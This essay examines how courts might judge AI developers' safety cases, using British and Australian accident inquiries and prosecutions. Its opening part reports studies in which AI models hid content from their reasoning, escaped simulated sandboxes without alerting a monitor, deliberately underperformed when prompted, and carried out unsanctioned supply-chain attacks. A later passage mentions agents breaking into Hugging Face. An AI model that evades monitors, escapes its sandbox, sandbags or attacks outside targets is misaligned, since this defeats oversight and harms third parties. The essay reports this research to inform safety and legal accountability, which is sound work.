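The fraction is also likely to change between models. Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make this possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

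凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could solve only those that would take about six. It also reports that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, although they had difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words.

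AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

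OpenAI expects the trend to continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) examines how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Better pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, made models better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could increase their control over what they write. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. They also describe monitorability as "a core pillar of our safety cases".

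Reading a model's reasoning is still worthwhile. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that it worked better than watching actions alone, and that frontier models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. AISI also considers monitors useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. A developer that watched only actions would have to explain why it did not read the reasoning too. A developer that relied on the reasoning would need to show it had measured its monitor's detection rate on the model it released, since a rate from last year's model could be badly out of date.

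### What tests can establish

Tests are much better at showing that something can happen than that it cannot. One success is enough to prove that a model has a dangerous ability. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI checked whether the model would attack outside targets when asked only to complete a cybersecurity test. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that it did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Other AI models simulated the whole environment, so the exact rate may differ in real use. But after that result, the developer of a similar agent could not easily call such an attack unforeseeable.

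A test can also show that a safeguard blocks a known attack. If a calendar invitation made Heron reveal passwords in March, and the repaired version ignores the same invitation every time, the developer has good evidence that it fixed that fault. The 100 further attempts that failed are weaker evidence about new attacks, because by the rule of three they support only the conclusion that fewer than 3 per cent of such attempts would succeed.

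It is harder to prove that an ability is absent, but test results can be enough when the model falls far short of it. If a model cannot write a working ten-line program, a jury can conclude without three million trials that it cannot break into a bank's computers. The argument is weaker if the model is close to having the ability or might be hiding it. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that AISI had found models could deliberately underperform when prompted to, but had no evidence by January 2026 that they did so spontaneously.

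Comparisons of test results with and without a safeguard are often the most useful results for a court, because they bear directly on whether the developer should have added that safeguard. In the invented case of the deleted database, a second monitor cut deletions from 40 to 2. The monitor is probably valuable even if dangerous situations are rarer in real use than in the test.

### When the probability is somebody's opinion

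A developer has no failures to count for the worst outcomes, so it may ask experts to estimate the risk. Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe within a year. Nine say one in ten million, and the tenth says one in a thousand. The median estimate is one in ten million, but the average is about one in ten thousand, a thousand times higher. The developer could truthfully report either figure, and a jury that saw only one would not know how much the experts disagreed.

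In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) accepts the technical definition of risk as likelihood multiplied by severity, but denies that risk is an objective truth to be calculated. Some uncertainties, such as how people will use a system, are hard to quantify. Habli argues that developers should state how confident they are that a system is safe, which depends on how well the protections work and what the developers have had to assume.

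A jury should therefore give an expert's probability no more weight than the expert's reasons for it deserve. It helps to know whether the experts answered separately before discussing the question, and whether their earlier predictions came true about as often as they said. An expert who gave each of a hundred events a 10 per cent chance, and saw about ten of them happen, deserves more trust than one with no record. But even a good record on common events is weak evidence of accuracy on events with a probability of one in ten million, because nobody has made enough such forecasts to check.

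Lawyers should also test whether changing the estimate would change the decision, as HSE expects companies to do with a cost-benefit analysis. If a risk of one in a hundred thousand would have required another safeguard, and the experts cannot confidently distinguish that risk from one in ten million, the developer should probably have added the safeguard.

### The chance of harm and the standard of proof

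The risk of an accident and the standard of proof are both probabilities, so they are easy to confuse. On the balance of probabilities, the company has to prove that its precautions were, more likely than not, reasonable. A small chance of harm does not prove this, so a defence lawyer would be wrong to argue that the company has met the standard because the chance of a disaster was only one in a thousand, far below 50 per cent.

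The likelihood of harm is only one of the things a jury has to weigh. A driver who runs a red light at three in the morning is careless even though they will probably not hit anyone. A surgeon may reasonably perform an operation that kills one patient in five if the patients would otherwise die.

The opposite mistake is to make the developer prove that the risk was below some tiny number, which none of the three possible defences requires. Even if nobody could have measured the risk of catastrophe to within a factor of a thousand, the developer can prove that it tested sensibly, acted on what it found and added the safeguards that were worth their cost.

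A subtler problem arises when the jury is unsure how large the risk was. A defence statistician could fairly point out that 95 per cent is a scientific convention, and that the balance of probabilities requires only more than 50 per cent. For someone who starts with no view about Heron's failure rate, 500 clean trials make it more likely than not that the rate is below about 0.7/500, or 0.14 per cent. That would mean at most 280 paid fakes a year instead of 1,200.

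The arithmetic is right, but a careful company would not plan for 280 fakes when it had about an even chance of facing more. Similarly, suppose the evidence available before release gave a 60 per cent chance that the yearly risk of a fatal accident was one in a million and a 40 per cent chance that it was one in a thousand. The developer faced both possibilities, which average to a risk of about one in 2,500, and its precautions had to be reasonable for a company in that position. The jury should not judge them as if the developer had known the risk was one in a million just because that figure was more likely.

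## Checking whether the safety case was true: Nimrod and the railways

After an accident, investigators can compare a safety case with what happened. British inquiries have done this for the Nimrod military aircraft and the railways, and a jury could ask an AI developer many of the same questions.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, refuelled in mid-air during a mission over Afghanistan. Soon afterwards the crew received fire and smoke warnings and turned towards Kandahar airfield. Six minutes after the first fire warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave explained in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013) that the crew had no chance of controlling the fire, because it started in a part of the lower fuselage that they could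 not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

An RAF Board of Inquiry concluded that leaking fuel had probably ignited on a hot-air duct. The defence secretary then asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to examine the wider causes, including the aircraft's safety case. The government published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, in October 2009.

*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the review's executive summary, traces the accident to three design decisions. The manufacturers fitted a hot-air duct in about 1969, added a second duct connected to it in about 1979, and installed permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. Fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached the ducting, which could be as hot as 400 degrees.

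A safety case was supposed to find dangers like this, and military regulations had required one since September 2002. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the work, and a Ministry of Defence (MOD) project team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. According to an extract from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work took nearly four years in total, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000.

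Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that if the people who prepared it had worked with proper skill and care, they would have found the fire risk and the aircraft would not have been lost.

### How an unfinished document won approval

BAE left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open", meaning nobody had properly resolved them, and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the danger of fire from the hot-air duct, was in both groups.

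BAE handed over its work at meetings in 2004. According to Haddon-Cave, it gave the misleading impression that the work was finished and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. For many of these hazards, its reports only vaguely recommended "further work". Haddon-Cave later told nuclear engineers that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint presentation on a warm afternoon (*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, 2017).

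QinetiQ's representatives approved BAE's work without having read any of its reports. The MOD team did not read them carefully, and it had given the project to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision. The team then had to deal with the hazards BAE had left open, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". Its former leader told the inquest that an explosion in that part of the aircraft had been graded "improbable", the trade website Army Technology reported. He also acknowledged mistakes in the hazard assessment.

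Three organisations therefore had a chance to notice that the document was unfinished. They could have done so without specialist knowledge of aircraft, by counting the entries marked "Open". A court should expect the same basic check from anyone who approves an AI safety case. An outside evaluator's approval is evidence only about the material the evaluator reviewed, which may have been just a slide presentation.

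### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave thought people had been so careless because nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying, and so treated the safety case as paperwork.

Thirty years of flying was evidence of safety, but weaker than it looked. If the fleet had flown 300,000 hours without a fire of this kind, the rule of three would support only the claim that such fires happen less than once in 100,000 hours, and a rate that high would be poor for an aircraft carrying 14 people.

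The RAF also flew Nimrods much more heavily from the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and the ageing fleet was becoming harder to maintain. Many of those 30 years provided little evidence of how an old aircraft would cope with frequent refuelling in the air.

Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and people came to treat the leaks as normal. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The safety case was not finished for another four months, so the people writing it had time to reopen H73.

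An RAF review team had given a more general warning in 1998. It reported low staffing, declining experience and a growing conflict between shrinking resources and the demands of keeping an old aircraft flying. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the full review, quotes the notes of a meeting that dismissed the report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus".

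The same chapter describes the pressure on the MOD team. The organisation above it had to cut costs by 20 per cent in about five years while supporting two wars. The team's leader said he at times felt "abandoned" by his superiors. Haddon-Cave accepted that these pressures partly explained individual failures, but did not excuse them. An overworked safety engineer at an AI company might also deserve some sympathy, but the company could hardly rely on the engineer's workload to prove due diligence, because it decided how many engineers to employ.

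AI developers have their own version of the "safe anyway" assumption. Suppose four versions of an agent have caused no known harm, and the fifth can work unattended for days instead of minutes. The earlier record is weak evidence that the fifth version is safe, because it comes from agents that worked unattended for only minutes.

### Twelve faults and a new name

Haddon-Cave found similar weaknesses in military safety cases generally and listed twelve of them in the 2017 speech. These weaknesses overlap with the academic criticisms of safety cases, but they came from an investigation of documents used to keep aircraft flying.

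| Where the problem lay | Faults |
|---|---|
| Writing | Too long; obscure language; as much attention to trivial hazards as to catastrophic ones; cost out of proportion to the risk |
| Authors | Outside consultants who might never have seen the aircraft; too little input from the people who flew and maintained it |
| Purpose | Written only to comply with rules; set out to show that the aircraft was safe; collected decades-old design papers; ignored the effects of age |
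| Later use | Auditors checked the process and not the substance; the document then sat on a shelf |

The second problem was severe in the Nimrod safety case. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, had helped write it, and very few people there knew it existed.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "Risk Cases", to remind authors that they were managing risk, not assuming safety. Each aircraft type would have one case and one register of risks, kept up to date throughout its life. The armed forces and their regulator would write the case themselves, with a major role for front-line crews and maintainers. The case should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite", or SHAPED for short.

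He also endorsed advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly at the University of York that authors should argue that "the risks are controlled" instead of "the system is safe", and should identify where more work was needed. An AI developer facing a reverse burden should prefer the York wording, because an argument about how it controlled each risk is directly about its precautions.

Haddon-Cave's idea that a safety case should be "home-grown" is harder to apply to AI. A frontier developer usually writes its own safety case, but it is also the manufacturer, so its position is closer to BAE's than to the RAF's. The equivalent of RAF Kinloss would be the staff who run the model every day and the customers who depend on it. They know how people use the system, and they would suffer some of the consequences if the safety case were wrong.

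Keeping a safety case "document-lite" also conflicts with a defendant's need for a record of what it considered and rejected, although the detailed reasons could go in the risk register.

Haddon-Cave, who became a High Court judge, kept speaking about Nimrod to other industries. In 2013 he warned the oil industry about three "comfort blankets": complexity, compliance and consensus. He wanted a questioning culture where people asked "What if?" and "Can you prove it?", and thought every safety meeting needed an awkward person at the back of the room. In 2017 he warned that the diagrams many engineers use to set out safety arguments could grow yards long and mesmerise their readers. He still considered safety cases invaluable when used properly.

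The MOD set up an independent Military Aviation Authority in April 2010, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The new name for safety cases did not last, and the UK government's *MASSC Issue 3*, a later manual for military aviation, still calls them safety cases. It recommends dividing the main claim into one claim that the aircraft is safe to operate and another that its crews and managers are operating it safely. An AI developer could usefully make the same division, because a model that passed every test can still be dangerous if somebody gives it access to the wrong computers.

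### Severe criticism and no trial

When the review appeared, the victims' families considered seeking corporate manslaughter charges against the contractors (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Nimrod families may pursue corporate manslaughter charges*). But the modern offence dates only from April 2008 and does not cover earlier deaths.

The RAF police opened an investigation in December 2009. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *An RAF officer faces court martial over Nimrod deaths* (2011) reported that investigators had found enough evidence to charge the officer who had led the MOD team, and that they planned to refer the case to military prosecutors. It also reported that the MOD had paid £15 million in compensation after a long legal battle.

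The officer was never prosecuted. Owen reported in *Silence thwarts justice for Nimrod victims* that investigators told one victim's parents there was no "realistic prospect" of convicting him, and that he faced no disciplinary action either. He had answered "no comment" to every question. Nearly everyone else the investigators asked for a statement refused, and the victim's mother said she had been told that BAE's staff sent identical letters declining to take part. BAE replied, correctly, that they had no legal obligation to take part.

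Silence worked because the investigators had to prove everything. A company charged with an offence like the one Slabe proposes could not rely on silence so easily, because it would have to prove that it took precautions. If its engineers refused to testify, the jury would have only the documents, and a safety case with 40 per cent of its hazards still open would be poor evidence of reasonable care.

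### Safety cases on a privatised railway

Britain introduced safety cases for the whole railway in 1994, when it was breaking up the nationalised industry. Railtrack, which took over the track and signals, needed HSE to accept its safety case. Train companies submitted theirs to Railtrack, which therefore had to check the safety arguments of its own customers.

On 19 September 1997 a Great Western express passed a red signal at Southall, west of London, and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The express had two systems that might have prevented the crash. One, which sounds a warning in the driver's cab, was out of order. The other, automatic train protection, can stop a train that is about to pass a red signal, but it was switched off. If a safety case listed either system as a safeguard, it was wrong about that train at the time of the crash.

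Prosecutors charged the company and the driver with manslaughter. According to the National Archives, they dropped the charges in July 1999, and Great Western Trains pleaded guilty to an offence under the Health and Safety at Work Act. The company paid a £1.5 million fine. To convict it of manslaughter, prosecutors would have had to prove that a senior individual was guilty. The offence of corporate manslaughter, introduced in 2008, removed that requirement.

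The inquiry into Southall had to wait for the criminal case, and its main hearing did not open until 20 September 1999, two years and a day after the crash. Fifteen days later, a Thames Trains service passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, on the same line into Paddington, and collided almost head-on with another Great Western express. The crash killed 31 people and injured more than 350, according to the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which now regulates railway safety.

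### The ninth train to pass signal SN109

Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, also led this one. The immediate cause was that the driver passed signal SN109 at red. Thompsons Solicitors' *Cullen 2 Railtrack 0* points out that drivers had passed it at red eight times before in just over five years. The Independent reported that Cullen found "a lamentable failure" by Railtrack to respond to earlier incidents. Railtrack had several groups working on similar problems, which caused confusion.

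According to Railway Gazette, the root cause appeared to be the track and signalling layout British Rail adopted when it remodelled the approaches to Paddington between 1989 and 1992. Cullen also criticised Thames Trains' training of the driver, who had joined the industry only that February. The company had decided in 1998 not to fit automatic train protection.

Haddon-Cave later summarised the evidence Cullen heard about how railway companies used their safety cases. Companies relied too much on outside experts. An assistant chief inspector of railways told Cullen's inquiry that this was "completely ineffective", because a safety case would not work unless the company wrote it in-house and involved everyone affected. Senior executives who had consulted their employees were surprised at how valuable the contributions were.

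Many companies wrote their safety cases mainly to satisfy the regulations. Auditors then relied on the paperwork instead of checking what was happening on the track. One former railway inspector said the auditors seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

Cullen worried that safety cases were becoming bureaucratic. He thought a company could leave some details of its risk assessments out of the safety case, as long as it identified the methods and told readers where to find the rest. HSE's offshore rule is stricter because it requires a safety case to be self-contained, but more managers would probably read one written Cullen's way.

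Haddon-Cave repeated in his speeches that a safety case should be an aid to thinking, and in 2013 he acknowledged that the idea came from Cullen. At Ladbroke Grove, for example, anyone thinking about how trains might collide outside Paddington should have started with the signal that drivers kept passing at red.

### Guilty pleas and a change of regime

Thames Trains pleaded guilty to health and safety offences over the driver's training, and a court fined it £2 million in 2004. Network Rail, which had taken over from Railtrack, pleaded guilty over the failures at the signal and received a £4 million fine in 2007.

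All three railway companies therefore admitted their offences, so no jury had to decide whether a safety case helped to prove that a company had done everything reasonably practicable. These prosecutions are weak evidence of how such a defence would fare, but they suggest that the companies and their lawyers did not expect it to succeed.

From the end of 2000, HSE took over the job of accepting train companies' safety cases, which ended Railtrack's awkward role. In 2006 new regulations abolished railway safety cases. Train companies now need a safety certificate, and the companies that run the track need a safety authorisation. To get either, a company must show that it has an adequate safety management system.

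The change means that the railway industry no longer has to submit a single written argument that its operations are safe enough. AI developers are in a similar position under American disclosure laws. The change does not prove that safety cases had failed on the railways, because Britain was also bringing its rules into line with a European directive.

### Questions for an AI safety case

The Nimrod and railway inquiries suggest seven questions that a court could ask about an AI developer's safety case, none of which requires much knowledge of AI.

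| Question | What the inquiries found | What an AI developer should be able to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | The manufacturer wrote most of the Nimrod case, and air crews took no part | The authors' names and jobs, including people who run the system every day |
| Who read it before approving it? | QinetiQ approved BAE's reports unread | Each signatory's questions, with the answers |
| What was unfinished? | BAE left 40 per cent of hazards open | A count of open hazards at the front, and the name of whoever accepted each one |
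| What did it assume? | The Nimrod was "safe anyway" | Evidence for each assumption that applies to the current version and use |
| Which warnings did it leave out? | A duct ruptured in 2004, and drivers passed SN109 eight times | A comparison of the incident log with the list of hazards |
| What did it change? | The Nimrod still had an exposed hot duct and no fire suppression beside it | Safeguards added, uses withdrawn or releases delayed because of it |
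| Did anyone check it against reality? | Railway auditors followed paper trails | Results of unannounced checks on the live system |

A developer can fairly easily prepare good answers to the first two questions by choosing the right people to write the safety case and making the signatories read it. The question about changes is harder to answer with paperwork. If a safety case led the developer to delay a release by three weeks and add a second monitor, there will be messages, code and lost revenue as evidence. If a safety case changed nothing, the system may already have been well designed, but that explanation becomes hard to believe when the same thing happens over several releases.

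The question about warnings is probably the most useful to a prosecutor. In each of these accidents, people inside the organisation already had information about the danger. Similarly, an internal team had seen OpenAI's agents reaching the internet weeks before they broke into Hugging Face. The prosecutor could compare the developer's log of incidents before release with the list of hazards in its safety case, and ask about anything in the log that is missing from the list.

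An AI developer may have a good reason for leaving incidents out of its safety case, since it might log thousands of minor ones a month, too many for any safety case to discuss. It could instead count them by type in a table, explain which types it considered serious, and record who made that decision. Eight trains passing the same signal at red would stand out in such a table, although each incident might look like an ordinary driver's mistake on its own.

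A developer may have taken reasonable precautions even if the answers to these questions are bad, because a careless author can write a poor account of good engineering. But the developer would then have to prove its precautions by other means, and the poor document would already have damaged its witnesses' credibility.

### Hindsight and the criminal standard

A jury should not judge a safety case with the hindsight of an inquiry. Haddon-Cave knew which hazard had destroyed the aircraft before he opened the safety case. Suppose a document lists 100 hazards, of which 40 are open, and one of those 40 later kills people. Investigators will study that entry for months, but the author had to divide limited time among all 40. A fair court would ask whether the fatal hazard looked worse than the others at the time.

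That argument would not have helped much in the Nimrod case. The large number of open hazards was visible in 2004, and a fire that the crew could neither reach nor put out was an obvious hazard to examine first.

Inquiries also work under different rules of evidence from trials. The Nimrod Review had no statutory powers, sat in MOD premises and borrowed some of its staff from the ministry, although according to a comment in the London Review of Books extract, its conclusions left no doubt about its independence. Haddon-Cave could name ten people for significant criticism over the safety case and the cuts without proving anything beyond reasonable doubt, and none of them had the protections of a defendant at a trial.

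The cause of the fire was disputed, and most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could study it. Haddon-Cave considered an overflow during refuelling the most likely source of the fuel and a leaking coupling the next most likely. The coroner reached a different view, which Haddon-Cave rejected. BAE responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

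An inquiry can rank the possible causes and recommend fixing all of them. Prosecutors have to make the jury sure of everything they must prove, which under Slabe's offence includes the link between the AI system and the harm. They might not need to identify the exact fault. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the fuel had ignited on the hot duct, wherever it came from, and proof of that kind could be enough if courts followed *Chargot*. But if the evidence left a realistic possibility that something other than the developer's system had caused the harm, the jury would have to acquit, even if the safety case was as bad as Nimrod's.

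## Checking whether the safety case was followed: offshore and major-hazard prosecutions

The Nimrod safety case was already wrong when it was finished. A company can also write a sound safety case and then run the system differently, which nobody could discover just by reading the document. British offshore law makes it a crime to operate differently from the safety case, and prosecutors in Britain and Australia have brought several cases against companies whose practice fell short of what they had written.

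### A duty to follow the document

Regulation 28 of *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* requires the duty holder to ensure that people follow the procedures in its current safety case that may affect health, safety or the environment. The prosecution does not have to prove that anyone was hurt. The duty also lacks the words "so far as is reasonably practicable", so the duty holder cannot answer the charge by showing that a procedure was too expensive to follow.

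The accused has two defences and must prove whichever it uses. The first covers emergencies in which following the procedure would not have been in the best interests of people's health and safety and there was too little time to revise the safety case. The second covers offences that happened because another person broke a separate legal duty to cooperate on safety. For this defence, the accused must also prove that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to ensure that people followed the procedure.

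Suppose a similar law applied to the hospital system that suggests painkiller doses. The safety case requires every suggestion to go through the checking program, but one night a faulty update makes the program block correct doses too. The developer lets nurses work from a printed table until morning. It has departed from its safety case, but it could probably prove the emergency defence, though not if the nurses were still using the table six months later.

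Under such a law, the company must follow every safety procedure in the document. Heron's developer wrote that a person checks every payment alert within 15 minutes, so a check that took 20 minutes would technically be an offence. Prosecutors would be unlikely to pursue it. In guidance on the same duty in the earlier 2005 regulations, HSE told its inspectors to enforce the duty over significant matters, not over oversights or details that pose no serious risk.

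HSE expects realistic limits, and a revised safety case if the limits need to change. A cautious lawyer might still want to replace "within 15 minutes" with "promptly", but that word is too vague for anyone to be convicted of breaking it. Heron's slowest check in the trial took 13 minutes, so its developer could promise 30, which leaves some room and is still a definite limit.

Breaking a promise would also weaken a developer's position under section 40, even without an offence like the one in regulation 28. A company that had written that it would check every alert would struggle to persuade a jury that doing so was not reasonably practicable.

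### Keeping the safety case current

An offshore operator must thoroughly review its safety case at least every five years after its first acceptance, and send the regulator a summary within 28 days of each review. It must also revise the safety case whenever appropriate, including when there is a material change to the installation. If a revision makes a material change to the safety case, the operator must normally submit it three months in advance, and it has no effect until the regulator accepts it.

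Most AI models are in use for less than five years, and some are released less than three months apart. Anthropic published system cards for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and for Fable 5.2 in November. A developer working at that pace would have to submit the safety case for each version before releasing the previous one. The regulator can shorten the three months, but it would need enough staff to keep up.

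The offshore rules have a partial solution, because rig operators face a similar problem with wells. Drilling is dangerous, but operators do it too often to revise the safety case each time. The 2015 regulations do not count work on a well as a material change. Instead, the well operator must notify the regulator at least 21 days in advance, or 10 days for some work that doesn't involve drilling. An independent examiner reviews the plans, and the operator must not start if the regulator objects.

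Under a similar arrangement, an AI developer might only have to give notice of a routine update that passed a fixed set of tests, but would need approval before giving an agent new tools, removing a safeguard or releasing a much more capable model. HSE's older guidance also lets an operator describe several planned changes in one revision, with the date each takes effect.

Small updates can add up to a large change. If a model refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests and each of twelve monthly updates lowers that rate by half a percentage point, after a year it will refuse only 93 per cent. It will then comply with seven times as many dangerous requests as it did at the start, although no single update looked important. The developer should therefore compare each version with the one described in its safety case, as well as with last month's.

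Some changes cannot wait 21 days. If an activity significantly increases the risk of a major accident, regulation 29 requires the operator to bring the risk back down as far as is reasonably practicable, if necessary by suspending the activity. The operator must notify the regulator within 24 hours of acting. An AI developer that found a dangerous jailbreak could likewise restrict access first and revise the safety case afterwards.

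Operators must also keep the current safety case on the installation, where the crew can read it. After each audit, they must record the main findings, what they propose to do and by when, and what they then did. Similar records would be some of the best evidence that an AI developer on trial had followed its safety case.

### What acceptance by the regulator is worth

An offshore operator with an accepted safety case might argue at trial that experts in a public body had examined its precautions and let it go ahead.

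This argument has some merit. HSE treats a safety case as deficient if further measures to reduce the risk are reasonably practicable, so acceptance implies that its assessors did not identify any. The assessors also had no stake in the company's profits.

But HSE describes acceptance as a professional judgement that "does not mean that the installation is safe". The assessors rely on the document and whatever the operator tells them about it, and HSE states in its guidance that "No verification is involved." Unlike Nimrod's independent adviser, they have read the safety case, but they have not checked that it matches the platform. HSE regards an intentionally misleading safety case as a serious contravention because it removes the basis for the acceptance.

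HSE can accept a safety case that reveals breaches of the law, provided it includes a plan to correct each one. A prosecutor could then find the company's own account of a breach in the document it was relying on for its defence.

The regulator can also order revisions after it has accepted a safety case. If it doesn't accept the revisions, it can suspend the safety case, and the operator must then stop operating. The regulator can prohibit operation if it considers the proposed measures against a major accident insufficient.

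A regulator's acceptance of a company's safety case is not one of the defences in regulation 28, and no reported British or Australian judgment appears to have treated it as a defence to any other safety charge. No court appears to have reduced a fine because of it either. A jury could reasonably give acceptance some weight as evidence, especially if the assessors had asked about the precaution in dispute and the company had answered them accurately.

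### Longford: a jury trial about a study nobody did

The most useful contested trial followed an explosion at Esso's Longford gas plant in the Australian state of Victoria. On 25 September 1998 a pump failure stopped the flow of hot oil into a heat exchanger, a vessel in which the oil warmed a colder stream. The cold stream kept flowing, and the vessel cooled from its normal temperature of about 100 degrees to as low as minus 48, which made its steel brittle. When workers restarted the pumps about four hours after the failure, hot oil hit the cold metal and the vessel burst. The explosion and fire killed two workers and injured eight.

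Longford had no regulatory safety case. Esso instead had a large set of documents called the Operations Integrity Management System, which was supposed to identify, assess and control risks. A royal commission found the system so complex and poorly explained that managers and operators had trouble understanding it.

Esso had also planned a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, for 1995 on the part of the plant that later exploded. In a HAZOP, a team that includes engineers familiar with the plant goes through the equipment piece by piece and asks what would happen if the temperature, pressure or flow departed from normal. Esso included the study in successive budgets until 1998 but never carried it out, and nobody gave the commission a satisfactory reason.

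The Oil & Gas Journal reported in *Australian court convicts Esso for Longford gas plant explosion* (2001) that Esso pleaded not guilty to every charge. After a four-month trial, a jury convicted the company on 11 counts under Victoria's workplace safety law. The first charge concerned the failure to analyse hazards. O'Meara (2001), in *Impact of the Esso Verdicts on Engineering Practice*, explains that the jury had to be satisfied on this charge that there was a danger of the vessel becoming brittle, and that Esso had a practicable way of identifying the danger but did not use it.

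The judge ruled before the trial that the prosecution had to name the method by which Esso could have identified the hazard. The High Court adopted a similar rule for New South Wales nine years later in *Kirk*. Esso's prosecutors named the HAZOP, and Esso called an expert who testified that the results of such a study are neither predictable nor guaranteed, because so much depends on the people in the team.

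An AI developer might make the same argument about red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The argument failed at Longford even though the prosecution had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, so any doubt about whether a study would have found the danger should have helped Esso. The argument would be weaker still under a reverse burden, where the developer would have to prove that its precautions were sufficient and the same doubt would count against the developer.

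Esso's own records made its failure to do the study harder to defend. Esso had budgeted for the study several years running, so it evidently considered it affordable, and its parent company, Exxon, had directed that every plant more than 20 years old should have one. An AI developer that lists a test as "planned" in its safety case faces the same difficulty if it releases the model without running the test.

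O'Meara also points out that the explosion was not part of the first charge. The offence ran from 1 January 1993 until the day of the accident, and prosecutors could have brought the charge at any time in those years. Under Slabe's AI offence, by contrast, prosecutors would have to wait for serious harm.

Another charge concerned monitoring of the vessel's temperature. The chart recorder was not working, and could not register temperatures below zero anyway. Ice had formed on the pipework, which the prosecution said would have alerted any competent engineer, but Esso had moved its engineers to Melbourne, 200 kilometres away. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it relied on a monitor that cannot detect the failure it is supposed to catch and had nobody on duty who could recognise the failure by other means.

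A jury's verdict does not bind later juries, and the Longford jury gave no reasons. O'Meara therefore went too far in thinking the verdict would make it easier to prosecute companies that fail to find a hazard, because "The Law loves a precedent". The judge, Philip Cummins, did give reasons when sentencing Esso. He considered it obvious and fundamental that a company running a major hazardous plant must identify the hazards.

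Cummins fined Esso A$2 million, including the maximum penalty for the missing hazard analysis and for failing to train employees about the dangers of cold equipment. The judge gave Esso credit for its safety awards and long periods without an injury, but held against it three earlier safety convictions and its attempts to blame its operators, whom it had never trained to deal with the danger. The judge also thought the company had shown little remorse.

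The royal commission recommended that Victoria make operators of major hazardous plants submit safety reports to the government. Longford now has a safety case, and Esso Australia's *Longford safety case summary* describes it for the public.

### Coogee: a safety case offered in mitigation

A safety case featured in the prosecution of Coogee Resources, which operated the *Jabiru Venture*, a floating oil production and storage vessel in the Timor Sea. In May 2006 the crew was replacing anodes, metal bars weighing 40 to 50 kilograms, inside a cargo tank. Gerard Weldon, who had started work on the vessel nine days earlier, stepped off the edge of an unguarded platform and fell 4.7 metres. He broke both wrists and badly injured a knee.

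Coogee pleaded guilty to failing to take all reasonably practicable steps to keep the vessel and the work on it safe. The judgment of the Northern Territory's chief magistrate, Jenny Blokland, in *Clary v Coogee Resources (Ashmore Cartier) Pty Ltd* (2007), lists eleven failures, most of them concerning precautions that the company's own system should have produced:

| What Coogee's system required | What happened |
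|---|---|
| A safety analysis of each task in the job | Staff reused an analysis from several years earlier, when all the anodes went on the tank floor and nobody worked at height |
| Written instructions attached to each work permit | Supervisors signed the permits without them |
| At least two lights at each work site | The crew had one light for the whole tank |
| A harness for work at height outside guardrails | Nobody wore one, although the vessel had suitable harnesses |

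The reused analysis was boilerplate that looked harmless. It warned of "slips, trips and falls" and required alertness, which would fit almost any job on a ship, but it did not mention falling from one level to another. An AI developer that copies a chatbot's test plan into an agent's safety case risks a similar omission.

One of the eleven failures refers to the safety case, but the charge is ambiguous. Coogee was charged with not adopting measures against falls "in its Safety Case and Safety Management System". That could mean that the safety case lacked the necessary steps or that the crew ignored them. Coogee accepted that it should have required somebody to sign off that a job's precautions were complete, which suggests that the system had a gap. Under Slabe's offence, a developer would have to worry about both, because it could follow an inadequate safety case perfectly and still fail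 to prove that its precautions were reasonable.

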